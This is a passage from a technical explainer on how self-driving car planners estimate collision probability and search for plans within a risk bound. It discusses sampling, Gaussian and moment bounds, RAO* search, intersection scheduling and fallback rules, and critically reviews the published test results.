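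$$P_t=\int_{A_t}p_t(x)\,dx$$

A_t is the enlarged outline and p_t is the density of the cloud.

The calculated probability also depends on the outline used for each car. A circle around a car 5 meters long and 2 meters wide has a radius of 2.7 meters. If two such cars pass each other with their centers 3.5 meters apart, their circles overlap, so the software treats a collision as certain even though the cars are 1.5 meters apart. If each car is instead covered by three circles with a radius of 1.3 meters, placed along its length, one car's circles don't overlap the other's. As long as the circles cover the whole car, they can overestimate the risk but not underestimate it.

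### Sampling possible futures

The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws many possible futures at random and counts how many contain a collision. It works for any forecast and any vehicle shape. If each sample is a complete path, it counts a collision only once, however long the cars overlap.

Sampling is slow when collisions are rare. The software needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a risk of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value. It needs about 50 million for an equally precise estimate of a 0.0002% risk, the bound that the EU's figure implied for a contested turn. Even showing with 95% confidence that a risk is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no collisions.

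Sampling can overestimate or underestimate the risk, but with too few samples it usually misses a rare collision and estimates the risk as zero. Importance sampling draws dangerous futures more often and corrects for this, so it needs fewer samples. Wang, Huang and colleagues object that such methods don't usually guarantee both the running time and the size of the error.

### Formulas for Gaussian uncertainty

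If the forecast is a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, a formula can replace the samples. The simplest case looks only at the clearance between the cars, which is negative when they overlap. If the clearance has mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\Pr(\text{clearance}\le 0)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a mean clearance of three standard deviations, the collision probability is 0.13%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes only 3.1 standard deviations.

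On a real road the cloud has two dimensions, and no simple formula gives the share of it that falls inside an outline. The risk-assessment paper by Wang and colleagues uses an ellipse as the outline, which fits a vehicle fairly tightly and can be scaled to allow for the sizes of both vehicles. Statisticians have numerical methods for calculating the share inside an ellipse. Imhof's method keeps the error within a known limit, and another method is faster but less accurate. When a forecast contains several maneuvers, each with its own bell curve, the software calculates the risk for each and weights it by the maneuver's probability.

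Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, cover both vehicles with overlapping circles and account for uncertainty about which way the other vehicle is facing. They build on *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025), which proved that this approach never underestimates the collision probability at a given moment. On a laptop, one estimate took 0.25 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.42 milliseconds with three. Including the severity of the collision added less than 0.01 milliseconds.

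The proof covers the vehicles' shapes but not errors in the forecast. If the true spread is 20% larger than forecast, a calculated risk of 0.1% is actually about 0.5%. Such errors are likely when the software learned the spread from a few recorded drives. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calculates how far the estimated mean and variance may be from the true ones and tightens the constraint accordingly.

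### Bounds from the mean and variance

Real forecasts often aren't Gaussian. Even if a driver's acceleration and steering follow Gaussian distributions, the resulting positions generally don't, because a car moves along curves. A Gaussian also gives some probability to positions that the oncoming car couldn't reach in two seconds.

Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, avoid choosing a shape. They use inequalities that hold for every distribution with a given mean and variance. The most general is Cantelli's inequality, which for a positive mean clearance states that

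$$\Pr(\text{clearance}\le 0)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2}$$

If the mean clearance is three standard deviations, this inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 10%. Two other inequalities give tighter bounds, one if the distribution has a single peak and the other if it is also symmetric. The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of half a meter.

| What the planner assumes about the clearance | Risk at three standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 0.1% | Mean clearance needed |
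|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 3.1 | 1.5 m |
| Single peak, symmetric (Gauss) | at most 2.5% | 14.9 | 7.5 m |
| Single peak (Vysochanskij-Petunin) | at most 4.4% | 21.1 | 10.5 m |
| Only the mean and variance (Cantelli) | at most 10% | 31.6 | 15.8 m |

A car that needs 15.8 meters of clearance cannot pass oncoming traffic on an ordinary street. But when the mean clearance is three standard deviations, the collision probability can actually reach Cantelli's 10%. This happens if the clearance is zero one time in ten and 3.33 standard deviations the rest of the time. A forecast in which the oncoming driver probably slows but might drive on can have a similar distribution.

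The planner can therefore get a tighter bound on the collision probability by treating each maneuver separately, as Wang, Jasour and Williams prove. Suppose the other driver slows with a probability of 90%, leaving 20 meters of clearance, and otherwise drives on, leaving 5 meters, with a standard deviation of half a meter in both cases. Cantelli's inequality applied to the whole mixture gives a bound of 5.7%, because the gap between the two maneuvers greatly increases the variance. Applying the inequality to each maneuver and weighting the results by the maneuvers' probabilities gives 0.16%.

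They tested the method on 100 simulated U-turns, with ten risk limits and two kinds of forecast. The planner looked five seconds ahead in 50 steps, and the 2,000 optimizations took an average of 12.9 milliseconds each, including the search for a path. One kind of forecast cut off each bell curve at two standard deviations, because a car's possible positions are limited. With those forecasts, the planner found a path more often and the paths were better.

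The limits were loose, though. In one example, the planner allowed a risk of 0.05% at each step, which adds up to 2.5% over the plan, 25 times the 0.1% used in many research examples. The researchers wrote the forecasts by hand and assumed that other drivers would not react to the self-driving car. They also acknowledge that their bounds can be too conservative.

Tighter bounds require more information about the distribution. The risk-assessment paper uses sums-of-squares programming, in which a computer searches for a polynomial that is at least 1 wherever the cars collide and never negative elsewhere. The polynomial's average value is at least the collision probability, and the computer can calculate that average from the averages of higher powers of the position. A higher-degree polynomial can follow the edge of the collision region more closely but takes longer to find.

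Wang's 2020 master's thesis, *Moment-based risk-bounded trajectory planning for autonomous vehicles*, combines the two approaches. The planner uses the fast inequalities to search for a path, then uses a slower, tighter check to redistribute the risk budget for the next search. In his tests, this significantly lowered the average cost of the paths, and they remained safe.

### Over-estimates on reachable sets

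A planner that checks the risk every tenth of a second can miss a collision between two checks. Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, present a planner that covers whole intervals of time and still avoids most of the caution of Cantelli's inequality. It works in four steps:

1. Before the drive, a program calculates a reachable set for each maneuver and each short interval. This is a region that contains every place the ego vehicle could occupy during the interval, including tracking errors.
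2. On the road, the planner enlarges each region by the size of the other vehicle and covers it with small right-angled triangles.
3. Within each triangle, it replaces the forecast's density with a quadratic curve that is never lower than the density.
4. It calculates the volume under each curve with an exact formula and adds up the results over all triangles, intervals and vehicles.

Each replacement can only raise the total, so the result is never lower than the risk implied by the forecast. The forecast can have almost any smooth shape.

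Liu and colleagues compared single-interval estimates with results from a million random samples, in 3,000 cases for each type of distribution. CCPBA, an earlier method based on reachable sets, handles only Gaussian forecasts in this test. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Average error, Gaussian | Largest error, Gaussian | Average error, several peaks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
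| RADIUS | 0.7 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 ms |
| Cantelli | 17.7 | 34.2 | 47.3 | 0.02 ms |
| CCPBA | 18.8 | 21.5 | not tested | 1.10 ms |

RADIUS is far more accurate than the others, but its average error of 0.7 percentage points is seven times a risk bound of 0.1%. The error may be smaller when the risk is tiny, but the averages don't show whether it is.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the formula with 100 random samples for each vehicle and interval, finding a plan took 3.3 to 4.8 seconds instead of 0.41, which exceeded the planner's three-second limit. The sampling versions also completed a lane change in about 60% of trials, compared with 80% for RADIUS.

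In 10,000 simulated drives along a kilometer of busy highway, with collision risk limited to 5% per plan, RADIUS completed 80.3% of the drives, stopped safely in 18.9% and crashed in 0.8%. A planner that avoided every position within five standard deviations of the forecast never crashed but completed only 61%.

The planner based on Cantelli's inequality crashed in 74.4% of the drives, although it overestimates risk far more than RADIUS does. It often rejected every plan, and unlike RADIUS, it had no emergency stop. It kept its speed and went on searching, sometimes until it hit the car in front. Overestimating risk is safe only if the car has a safe fallback when it rejects every other plan. The planner also checked the risk only at discrete times, not continuously.

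RADIUS also made 1,000 simulated left turns across traffic at each of five collision-risk limits. Raising the limit from 1% to 50% cut the average time for a completed turn from 8.9 to 5.9 seconds and raised the crash rate from zero to 4.4%. The crash rates were well below the limits, as expected from a method that overestimates risk. But the simulated vehicles followed the same distributions that the planner received as its forecasts, so the test checked the risk calculation but not the accuracy of the forecasts.

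### Adding up the moments

Most of these methods give a risk for one moment or interval, and the planner needs a risk for the whole maneuver. Suppose each of ten time steps carries a 1% risk. If the risks are independent, the total is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}=9.6\%$$

The union bound gives 10%. If the risks are fully correlated, so that the same 1% of futures produces a collision at every step, the total risk is 1%.

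The intersection planner of Khonji and colleagues multiplies across time steps as if they were independent. It samples positions from the two vehicles' flow tubes at each step, estimates the probability of a collision at that step, and then calculates

$$r=1-\prod_{t}(1-P_t)$$

In traffic, treating the steps as independent usually overestimates the risk, as the union bound does, because the risks at neighboring steps mostly come from the same possible crash. If the software divides a maneuver into 20 steps instead of ten, each still with a 1% risk, the calculated total rises from 9.6% to 18.2%, although the actual risk is unchanged.

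The formula can also underestimate the total risk, but only slightly when the risks are low. If the 1% risk at each of ten steps comes from a different set of futures, the true total is 10% and the formula gives 9.6%. So unlike the union bound, the formula does not guarantee an upper limit.

Sampling complete paths would avoid the problem, but a flow tube records only the average and spread of a driver's position at each step, not how the position at one step relates to the next. A planner can partly account for this relationship by assuming that steps are independent only within each maneuver, as the risk-assessment paper does. Suppose the oncoming driver has a 2% chance of driving on, and that doing so would create a 50% chance of overlap at each of the ten steps. The overall risk at each step is then 1%, and treating all the steps as independent again gives a total of 9.6%. If the planner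 first calculates the collision risk for "driving on", it gets almost 100%, and multiplying that by the 2% chance of the maneuver gives a total of 2%. The true figure is between 1% and 2%, depending on how closely the driver's positions at different steps are related.

### Collision rates

Another way to avoid counting the same crash repeatedly is to count entries into the ego vehicle's outline. A car that overlaps the outline for a second enters it only once. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) derives an upper bound on the rate of these entries. Adding up this bound over the maneuver gives an upper bound on the collision probability that doesn't grow as the software's time steps get shorter.

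Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, use a simpler rate. They calculate the probability of overlap at 24 chosen moments, convert each one into a rate λ, and combine the rates:

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{P_t}{1-P_t},\qquad \Pr(\text{collision})=1-\exp\!\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

They tested this on 446 overtaking maneuvers from a Formula One video game, each lasting up to six seconds. For comparison, they sampled 2,000 complete paths for the other car and checked each at 128 moments.

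| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 6.5 | 1.0 ms |
| Samples at each moment, risks added up | 13.5 | 1.2 ms |
| Moments treated as independent | 45.0 | 0.4 ms |
| Cars as circles, highest risk at any moment | 47.7 | 0.6 ms |
| Sampling complete paths | reference | 55.2 ms |

The independence assumption can produce an error of 45 percentage points when two cars run close together for several seconds. Weiss and Behl call that method overly cautious for racing.

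Their own method is much more accurate here, but it can underestimate brief dangers because it treats a probability as a rate per second. Suppose two cars' paths cross and the cars can overlap for only a tenth of a second, with a 50% probability of overlap throughout that time. The true risk is at least 50%, but the formula gives 9.5%. This matters more for a car turning across traffic, which may be in danger for only a fraction of a second, than for an overtaking car, which may spend seconds beside its rival. The method's average error of 6.5 percentage points is also far too large for checking a bound of 0.1%. The method may suit a racing driver choosing when to overtake, but a planner with a strict limit needs an estimate that errs on the high side.

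### Risk tables prepared in advance

Much of this work can be done before the drive, because vehicles at a known intersection follow a limited set of paths. For each point where paths cross, Khonji and colleagues build a table of collision risks, with an entry for every combination of the vehicles' progress along their maneuvers. They repeat this for several standard vehicle sizes.

During the drive, the planner looks up the entry and combines it with the output of intention recognition. In the left-turn example, the table would supply the one-half, and the planner would only have to multiply it by the probability that the other car drives on, without drawing any samples. Because the table is computed before the drive, each entry can use millions of samples, enough to estimate risks well below 0.1%.

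The tables stay small only if few maneuvers meet at each point. A five-second maneuver stored at six steps per second has 30 positions, so a table for two maneuvers has 900 entries, but one for four has 810,000. The entries also depend on the spread of the flow tubes, so the planner needs a different table if rain makes braking less predictable.

The circle method of Tolksdorf and colleagues calculates only the geometry in advance, finding which positions and angles make two vehicles of given sizes touch. This takes 1.6 seconds with two circles per vehicle and 6.5 seconds with three. The car then supplies the current positions and uncertainties, so the same preparation works on any street and in any weather. Each estimate takes 0.42 milliseconds to calculate, so a planner can make more than 2,000 per second.

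## Finding the best plan that stays within the limit

Calculating the collision risk of one maneuver can take less than a millisecond. But a plan combines several maneuvers and branches with each new observation, so there are soon too many possible plans for a computer to check before the car has to act. Engineers therefore search the plans selectively, or simplify the problem until standard optimization software can solve it.

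### The planning problem in symbols

The usual model is the chance-constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CC-POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the car cannot measure everything that matters, such as the oncoming driver's intention. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen maneuver. For driving, Huang and colleagues build the model from nine parts:

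| Symbol | Meaning | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒮 | Possible situations | Where both cars are, and whether the other driver is continuing or slowing |
| 𝒜 | Maneuvers open to the ego vehicle | Wait or turn |
| 𝒪 | Possible observations | Measured positions of the other car |
| T | Probability that one situation follows another | How the other car moves in each maneuver |
| O | Probability of each observation in each situation | How well a measured position fits "slowing" or "continuing" |
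| C | Cost of each maneuver | Time lost by waiting |
| 𝓑₀ | Belief state at the start | 50% continuing, 50% slowing |
| H | Planning horizon | Number of decisions ahead |
| Δ | Risk bound | 0.1% |

The planner looks for the plan π with the lowest expected cost among those that respect the bound:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[C_k+C_{k+1}+\dots+C_{k+H}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad er(\mathcal{B}_k\mid\pi)\le\Delta$$

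Here C_k is the cost of the maneuver at the present step k, and er is the execution risk, the probability of a collision within the horizon. For a plan with branches, the planner works it out from the end backward:

$$er(\mathcal{B})=r(\mathcal{B})+\big(1-r(\mathcal{B})\big)\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid\mathcal{B},\pi)\;er(\mathcal{B}_o)$$

r(𝓑) is the probability of a collision at the present step, o is an observation the car might make next, and 𝓑ₒ is the belief state after that observation. So the risk of a plan is the risk now plus, if nothing happens now, the average risk of its branches, weighted by how likely the car is to end up in each. Alyassi and Khonji prove the formula for the simpler case in which the car always knows the exact situation.

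### Searching for the turn

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues designed the search algorithm RAO\* (risk-bounded AO\*, named after an older method) to find the best plan without examining every one. In the left-turn example, suppose the ego vehicle has made four observations that looked like slowing, which leaves a 0.39% chance that the other car is continuing. Suppose also that turning in front of a continuing car causes a collision 90% of the time, rather than the 50% used earlier. An observation looks like slowing 80% of the time if the driver is slowing and 20% if the driver is continuing, so it still carries four-to-one weight. The risk bound is 0.1%, and the planner looks two decisions ahead.

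1. The search starts from the present belief state and lists the two maneuvers. Turning now carries a risk of 0.39% × 0.9 = 0.35%, more than three times the bound, so the search cuts that branch.
2. It expands "wait". About 80% of the time, the next measurement will look like slowing and lower the chance of "continuing" to 0.10%. Otherwise the measurement will raise that chance to 1.5%.
3. It lists the maneuvers again for both outcomes. Turning carries a risk of 0.09% if the measurement looked like slowing and 1.4% if it did not.
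4. It works backward with the formula and keeps the cheapest combination within the bound.

| Plan | Execution risk | Expected steps spent waiting | Within 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 0.35% | 0 | No |
| Wait, then turn whatever happens | 0.35% | 1 | No |
| Wait, then turn only if the next measurement looks like slowing | 0.07% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Wait twice | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The search returns the third plan, which contains a response to each possible observation. The car waits one step, takes its measurement and plans again.

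On a larger problem, the search cannot expand every branch this far, so it uses quick estimates for the branches it hasn't examined. In the MIT system, the cost estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal. The risk estimate must never be higher than the true risk. If a branch's estimated risk is above the bound, its true risk must be too, so the search can safely discard it. However, a car cannot stop the search early and follow the best plan so far, because that plan may include unexamined branches whose true risk is above the bound.

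With these figures, a bound of 0.1% allows the turn after five observations that look like slowing, when the risk is 0.09%. A bound of 1% allows it after four. If measurements arrive every tenth of a second, loosening the bound tenfold saves a tenth of a second. In theory, even the 0.0002% bound implied by the EU's figure would take only ten observations, because each one divides the odds by four. This assumes that the observations are independent evidence, which successive positions of the same car are not.

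Because the bound applies to an average over branches, a car can reject a turn that it had planned to make. Suppose the bound is 0.3% and the car has made three observations. The plan "wait, then turn if the next measurement looks like slowing" has an execution risk of 0.28%, because the average includes the cases in which the car doesn't turn. That is within the bound, so the car waits, and the next measurement does look like slowing. The car then plans again, finds that turning now has a risk of 0.35%, and keeps waiting, although its original plan was to turn. A regulator who sets a limit would therefore have to specify whether it applies when the car makes a plan or when it acts.

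RAO\* also considers only deterministic plans, as *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out. A planner that chose at random could use more of the permitted risk. If the bound is 0.1% and a turn carries a 0.35% risk, it could turn immediately 28% of the time and otherwise wait, for a total risk just under 0.1%. That satisfies the constraint, but whenever the car turns, the people in its way face more than three times the permitted risk.

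### The 2019 tests

Huang and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with perfect perception and 1,000 trials for each planner.

In the left-turn test, the self-driving car could wait or turn, and waiting carried a higher penalty. The researchers compared their planner with three others. The "conservative" planner always treated the other car's two possible maneuvers as equally likely. The "risky" one assumed that the other car would slow, so it turned immediately. The third turned as soon as the other car slowed by more than a set amount.

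The lane-change test took place on a two-lane road with three slower cars, each of which could also change lanes. The researchers placed these cars in the ego vehicle's way, for example with one beside and slightly behind it to block an early lane change. The times in the table are averages over the trials without a collision. The planner counted near collisions as failures too.

| Test | Planner | Trials without a collision | Time |
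|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Conservative | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Left turn | Risky | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Left turn | Acceleration threshold | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Left turn | Risk-bounded, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s |
| Lane change | Conservative | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Lane change | Risky | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Lane change | Risk-bounded, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 24.67 s |
| Lane change | Risk-bounded, Δ = 1% | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

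At the left turn, the risk-bounded planner was about a second faster on average than the conservative one. The other car yielded in roughly half the trials, so the planner saved about two seconds when it did. The risky planner failed in 43.2% of trials. If the other car drove on in half the trials, turning in front of it caused a collision about 86% of the time, which suggests that 90% is a reasonable figure for the worked example.

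The acceleration rule was slower and less safe than the risk-bounded planner. It failed when the other driver slowed slightly while driving straight on. A planner that uses a series of positions is less likely to turn because of one such slowdown, although the MIT recognizer sometimes made the same mistake.

Huang and colleagues also varied the bound at the left turn. With small bounds, the car had no collisions but waited longer. With larger bounds, it sometimes turned because of a wrong forecast, and with a bound of 100% it behaved almost exactly like the risky planner.

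A perfect score in 1,000 trials does not confirm a bound of 0.1%. If a planner fails with probability p in each trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 trials, this is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% bound. A planner with a 0.1% chance of failing each trial would complete all 1,000 without a failure 37% of the time, and one with a 0.2% chance would do so 14% of the time. Confirming the bound would have taken about 3,000 trials without a failure.

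The evidence for the looser bound is better. With Δ = 1%, the lane-change planner failed in two of 1,000 trials, which puts its failure rate below about 0.63% at the same confidence level. Each trial also contained many plans, and the 1% bound applied to each plan separately. So in this simulator, with perfect sensors and drivers who behaved much like the recorded ones, the planner stayed within the bound.

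### Why long plans take so long to find

In the lane-change test, the planner looked only two decisions ahead. Each of the three other cars could choose among three maneuvers, which gives 27 combinations at each step, 729 over two steps and 19,683 over three. The planner must calculate a collision risk for each possible future. With three cars and two decisions, this took 0.191 seconds, just under the 0.2 seconds available when planning five times a second. Huang and colleagues accept that two decisions is not ideal, but they rely on replanning to deal with later dangers and suggest looking further ahead when only one or two cars matter.

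In 2018, Huang and colleagues saved time by doing more of the computation before the drive. They prepared a maneuver library and an initial plan, so the car could quickly look up what to do as the scene changed. They also developed a version of RAO\* that reuses parts of the previous search when the car plans again. The 2019 system uses the ordinary version because the other drivers' estimated intentions keep changing, and the search would often have to start from scratch anyway.

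Good estimates of cost and risk help RAO\* solve very large problems quickly, but they are hard to design for unfamiliar surroundings. According to *Vulcan* (2018), the search may have to recompute its best plan each time it adds a situation, and in the worst case it goes through every possible plan. The paper proposes an alternative that learns from randomly sampled futures and needs only a rough guess at the best action in each situation.

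Alyassi and Khonji shrink the problem by merging branches. If the car reaches the same situation by two routes, their method stores it once, whereas a search tree stores it twice. They then write the whole problem as an integer linear program, a standard form for which fast commercial software exists. The method works like water flowing through pipes. One unit of probability enters at the present situation and divides among the situations that could follow. At each one, a share equal to the collision probability leaks out, and the total leakage is the execution risk:

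$$er(s_0)=r(s_0)+\sum_{\text{steps}}\;\sum_{\text{situations }s}r(s)\cdot\Pr(\text{reaching }s\text{ without a collision})$$

The software chooses one maneuver for each situation to minimize expected cost while keeping the probability of a collision at or below Δ.

The test used a simulated three-lane highway with six human-driven cars. The self-driving car could keep its speed, speed up, slow down or change lanes in either direction.

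| Decisions ahead | Situations, merged | Situations, as a tree | Exact solution, Δ = 5% | Exact solution, Δ = 10% | Rounding method, Δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,438 | 124,251 | 0.17 s | 0.15 s | 0.10 s |
| 5 | 7,666 | 2.0 million | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 | 20,576 | 31.8 million | 4.2 s | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 7 | 49,526 | over 500 million | 20.6 s | 10.6 s | 3.9 s |

Merging greatly reduces the number of situations, but finding the exact solution still takes too long for driving when the car plans more than four or five decisions ahead. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Merging also requires the model to treat the situation after each step as known. If the car is still inferring a driver's intention, two sequences of moves that end in the same positions can leave it with different beliefs, and the planner then can't merge them.

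The rounding method in the last column does not guarantee the best plan. It first solves an easier problem in which the plan may split its choice in a situation, for example 70% "keep speed" and 30% "change lane". It then picks one maneuver at random in those proportions, repeating this until the plan meets the risk bound. On the highway with a 5% bound, its plans were 3% to 5% worse than the best ones. In 100 runs on another test problem, a robot crossing a grid, the results never fell below 94% of the optimum. Alyassi and Khonji have no proof that the method will always do this well, but a poor result would waste time without reducing safety, because the method accepts only plans within the bound.

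They do prove a guarantee for limits on something that accumulates, such as a maximum 1% chance that a car spends more than ten seconds in the oncoming lane while overtaking. Tracking every possible total would take too much memory, so their method rounds the totals to coarser units. With a tolerance of 5%, the plan performs at least as well as the best plan under the exact limit, and it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 10.5 seconds, rather than ten.

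### Scheduling a whole intersection

Khonji and colleagues' 2022 intersection planner applies the same kind of integer program to many vehicles at once. Self-driving cars report their destinations by radio to a roadside computer, which assigns each one a maneuver. Human drivers follow traffic lights. The computer forecasts their movements and gives the self-driving cars a response for each possibility.

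Choosing maneuvers jointly for 16 cars with two options each would mean comparing 65,536 combinations at every step. The program avoids this by considering only the points where paths cross. Each crossing point involves just a few cars, so the program lists combinations only for those cars and requires each car to have the same maneuver at every point it passes. If each pair of cars can collide at only one point, the total risk is the sum of the risks at all the points. When the number of cars per point stays small, the program's size grows manageably with the number of cars and the planning horizon.

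The researchers simulated a four-way intersection used only by self-driving cars and compared their planner with a first-come, first-served system. The table gives each system's best throughput over several settings, in vehicles per minute.

| Risk bound | First come, first served | Integer program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 83 | 118 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 123 | 46% |
| 1% | 94 | 157 | 67% |
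| 5% | 96 | 164 | 71% |
| 15% | 103 | 166 | 61% |

The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 200%", which would normally mean three times the throughput. The body of the paper and its results support at most a doubling, from 83 to 166 vehicles per minute. That doubling requires a 15% bound and a first-come, first-served system that can only tell cars to wait or go. The gain is closer to 45% at the strict bounds, although the comparison favors the older system, which applied the bound to each car's maneuver separately and so could take more total risk.

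The highest throughputs have little practical use, because the computer makes a new plan every second. If every plan with a one-second horizon used its full 0.1% risk limit, the intersection would have 3.6 collisions an hour among about 7,400 vehicles, and with a 15% limit it would have 540. Most plans would use less than the limit, but the paper reports no collision counts to show how much less.

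Looking further ahead did not reliably help. With two maneuvers per car and a 0.01% bound, throughput fell from 110 vehicles per minute with a one-step horizon to 95 with three steps. The researchers explain that the same bound must cover three seconds instead of one, which makes it stricter. Two planners with the same Δ but different horizons are therefore not equally cautious.

With 16 cars and two maneuvers per car, solving the program took 0.014 seconds for one step, 0.23 for three, 0.66 for four and 6.7 for six. The researchers consider anything up to a second acceptable, which allows four steps. With three maneuvers per car, they accept two steps, although solving for two took slightly longer than a second.

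The test also shows why a risk bound needs a sensible objective. When the planner maximized only traffic flow, a car trying to turn left across an endless stream of traffic waited indefinitely. When the researchers added a reward that grew with waiting time, the car was able to turn after ten rounds.

### Postponing the decision

RAO\* and the integer programs choose from a short list of maneuvers. Other planners compute the path itself, choosing steering and speed from a continuous range. Many of these look for a single path that is acceptable whatever the other drivers do, so a small chance of an aggressive driver can make the car brake long before it needs to.

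A contingency planner instead gives the car a shared first segment and then a separate path for each possible intention. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, minimize

$$J_{\text{shared}}+\sum_{\lambda}p(\lambda)\,J_{\lambda}$$

where J_shared is the cost of the first segment, λ is one of the intentions, p(λ) is its probability and J_λ is the cost of the path for that case. The first segment has to be acceptable under every intention. The planner samples many candidate segments and paths, discards those above a 5% risk limit and combines the cheapest that remain. Its limit applies to probability multiplied by severity at the worst moment, with less weight on later moments, so it isn't comparable with Δ.

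The researchers tested the planner in simulation, in 30 overtaking maneuvers and 100 drives through a T-junction with two other cars.

| Planner | Overtaking time | Collision rate, overtaking | Distance covered, T-junction | Collision rate, T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path safe for every intention | never completed | 0 | 83.2 m | 0 |
| Most likely intention only | 3.71 s | 2.74% | 96.6 m | 3.94% |
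| Contingency, beliefs not updated | 4.46 s | 0 | 85.6 m | 0 |
| Contingency, beliefs updated | 3.84 s | 0 | 91.3 m | 0 |

The contingency planner was almost as fast as the one that considered only the most likely intention, and it had no collisions. At the T-junction it saved time by delaying the decision to brake, so when it had to yield, it braked harder and stopped closer to the other car. Computing a plan took 135 milliseconds on average with one other car and 204 with three.

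The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the car will know the other driver's intention by the time the paths separate, so the planner checks each later path against only one intention. In the left-turn example, it would assign the path for "slowing" no risk from a car that continues. RAO\* counts the 0.07% chance that the other car looks as if it is slowing, continues anyway and causes a collision. Mustafa and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by updating the beliefs and replanning at every step. They also found that the highest risk rose as the shared segment became shorter. At the T-junction, when that segment lasted two seconds or less, the car could not always find a path within the limit.

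*MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the length of the shared segment to the scene. Its planner simulates each maneuver with different reactions from nearby cars, and separates the paths only when the ego vehicle's simulated movements begin to differ noticeably. A later separation gives the car more time to find out what the others are doing. The planner uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, with a setting that controls how much, but it has no fixed limit on collision probability.

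In 100 simulated trials, another car cut in without regard for the ego vehicle. A planner without branches avoided a collision in 83% of them, one with a fixed separation time in 93%, and one with a flexible separation time in 96%. Adding the extra weight on bad outcomes raised this to 100%, with average hardest braking of 1.1 m/s², down from 3.5 m/s² for the planner without branches. The improvement from 83% is convincing, but the last step from 96% to 100% could be chance. By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a collision show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

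### Risk the planner leaves unused

A planner can also lose time by taking far less risk than its bound allows. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) compared the actual risk with the bound for a mobile robot moving among pedestrians. The robot's planner draws random samples of where each pedestrian might be and keeps the robot clear of all of them. It draws more samples when the bound is stricter. With six pedestrians and a bound of 5%, the highest risk on any planned path was 0.94%, and the robot came to a standstill for more than two seconds in 16% of the trials.

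They solve this by running three planners at once, with risk bounds of 5%, 10% and 20%. A separate program then calculates the risk of each path, and the robot follows the least cautious one whose calculated risk is below 5%. With six pedestrians, this raised the highest risk to 4.5%, cut the average trip from 18.2 to 16.1 seconds and reduced the standstills to 5%. The robot spent 88% of the time following the planner with the 20% bound.

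The gain depends on calculating the risk accurately, because an overcautious bound also protects against forecast errors. In the hardest test, ten pedestrians could suddenly change direction. The strict planner had a collision in 1 of 100 trials and the combined system in 2, a difference too small to interpret. The planner with the 20% bound had collisions in 8. The 5% limit here applies to one pedestrian at one moment, so a path could stay below it at each of its 20 steps and still have a much higher total risk.

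### When no plan is good enough

At the left turn, the ego vehicle can nearly always wait. Once it is halfway across the oncoming lane, every remaining plan may exceed the bound, and the planner needs a rule for that case. The designs differ:

- The robot of Mustafa and colleagues brakes as hard as it can.
- The contingency planner RACP follows the path with the lowest risk that the car can physically drive.
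- The planner of Li and colleagues has fallback maneuvers, such as pulling over or emergency braking, that avoid everywhere the other cars are forecast to go.
- The intersection computer of Khonji and colleagues stops all vehicles and turns all the lights red if a vehicle departs seriously from its expected path, and waits until that vehicle has left.

Full braking is easy to program and usually right on an open road, but it can be the worst choice in the middle of a turn. Suppose that completing the turn carries a 2% risk and stopping in the oncoming lane carries 5%. A planner that always brakes would still stop, as the robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's example did in the path of a speeding car. Choosing the path with the lowest risk avoids this mistake, but only if the forecast is still reliable. It may not be, because a car is most likely to be in this position when its forecast has just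 been wrong.

A fallback also lets the car exceed the 0.1% bound whenever it has no better option. A planner that looks only two decisions ahead can put the car in that position even if every earlier plan stayed within the bound. A stricter design would let the car begin a turn only if, for every likely reaction of the other driver, it would still have an acceptable plan at each later step. That would require planning further ahead, which these planners have little time to do.

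## Checking whether the predicted risk matches what happens

A self-driving car can crash more often than its risk bound allows even if its planner stays within the bound on every turn, because the planner checks the bound against its own estimate of the risk. The bound limits real risk only if those estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time.

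### Reliability tables and scores

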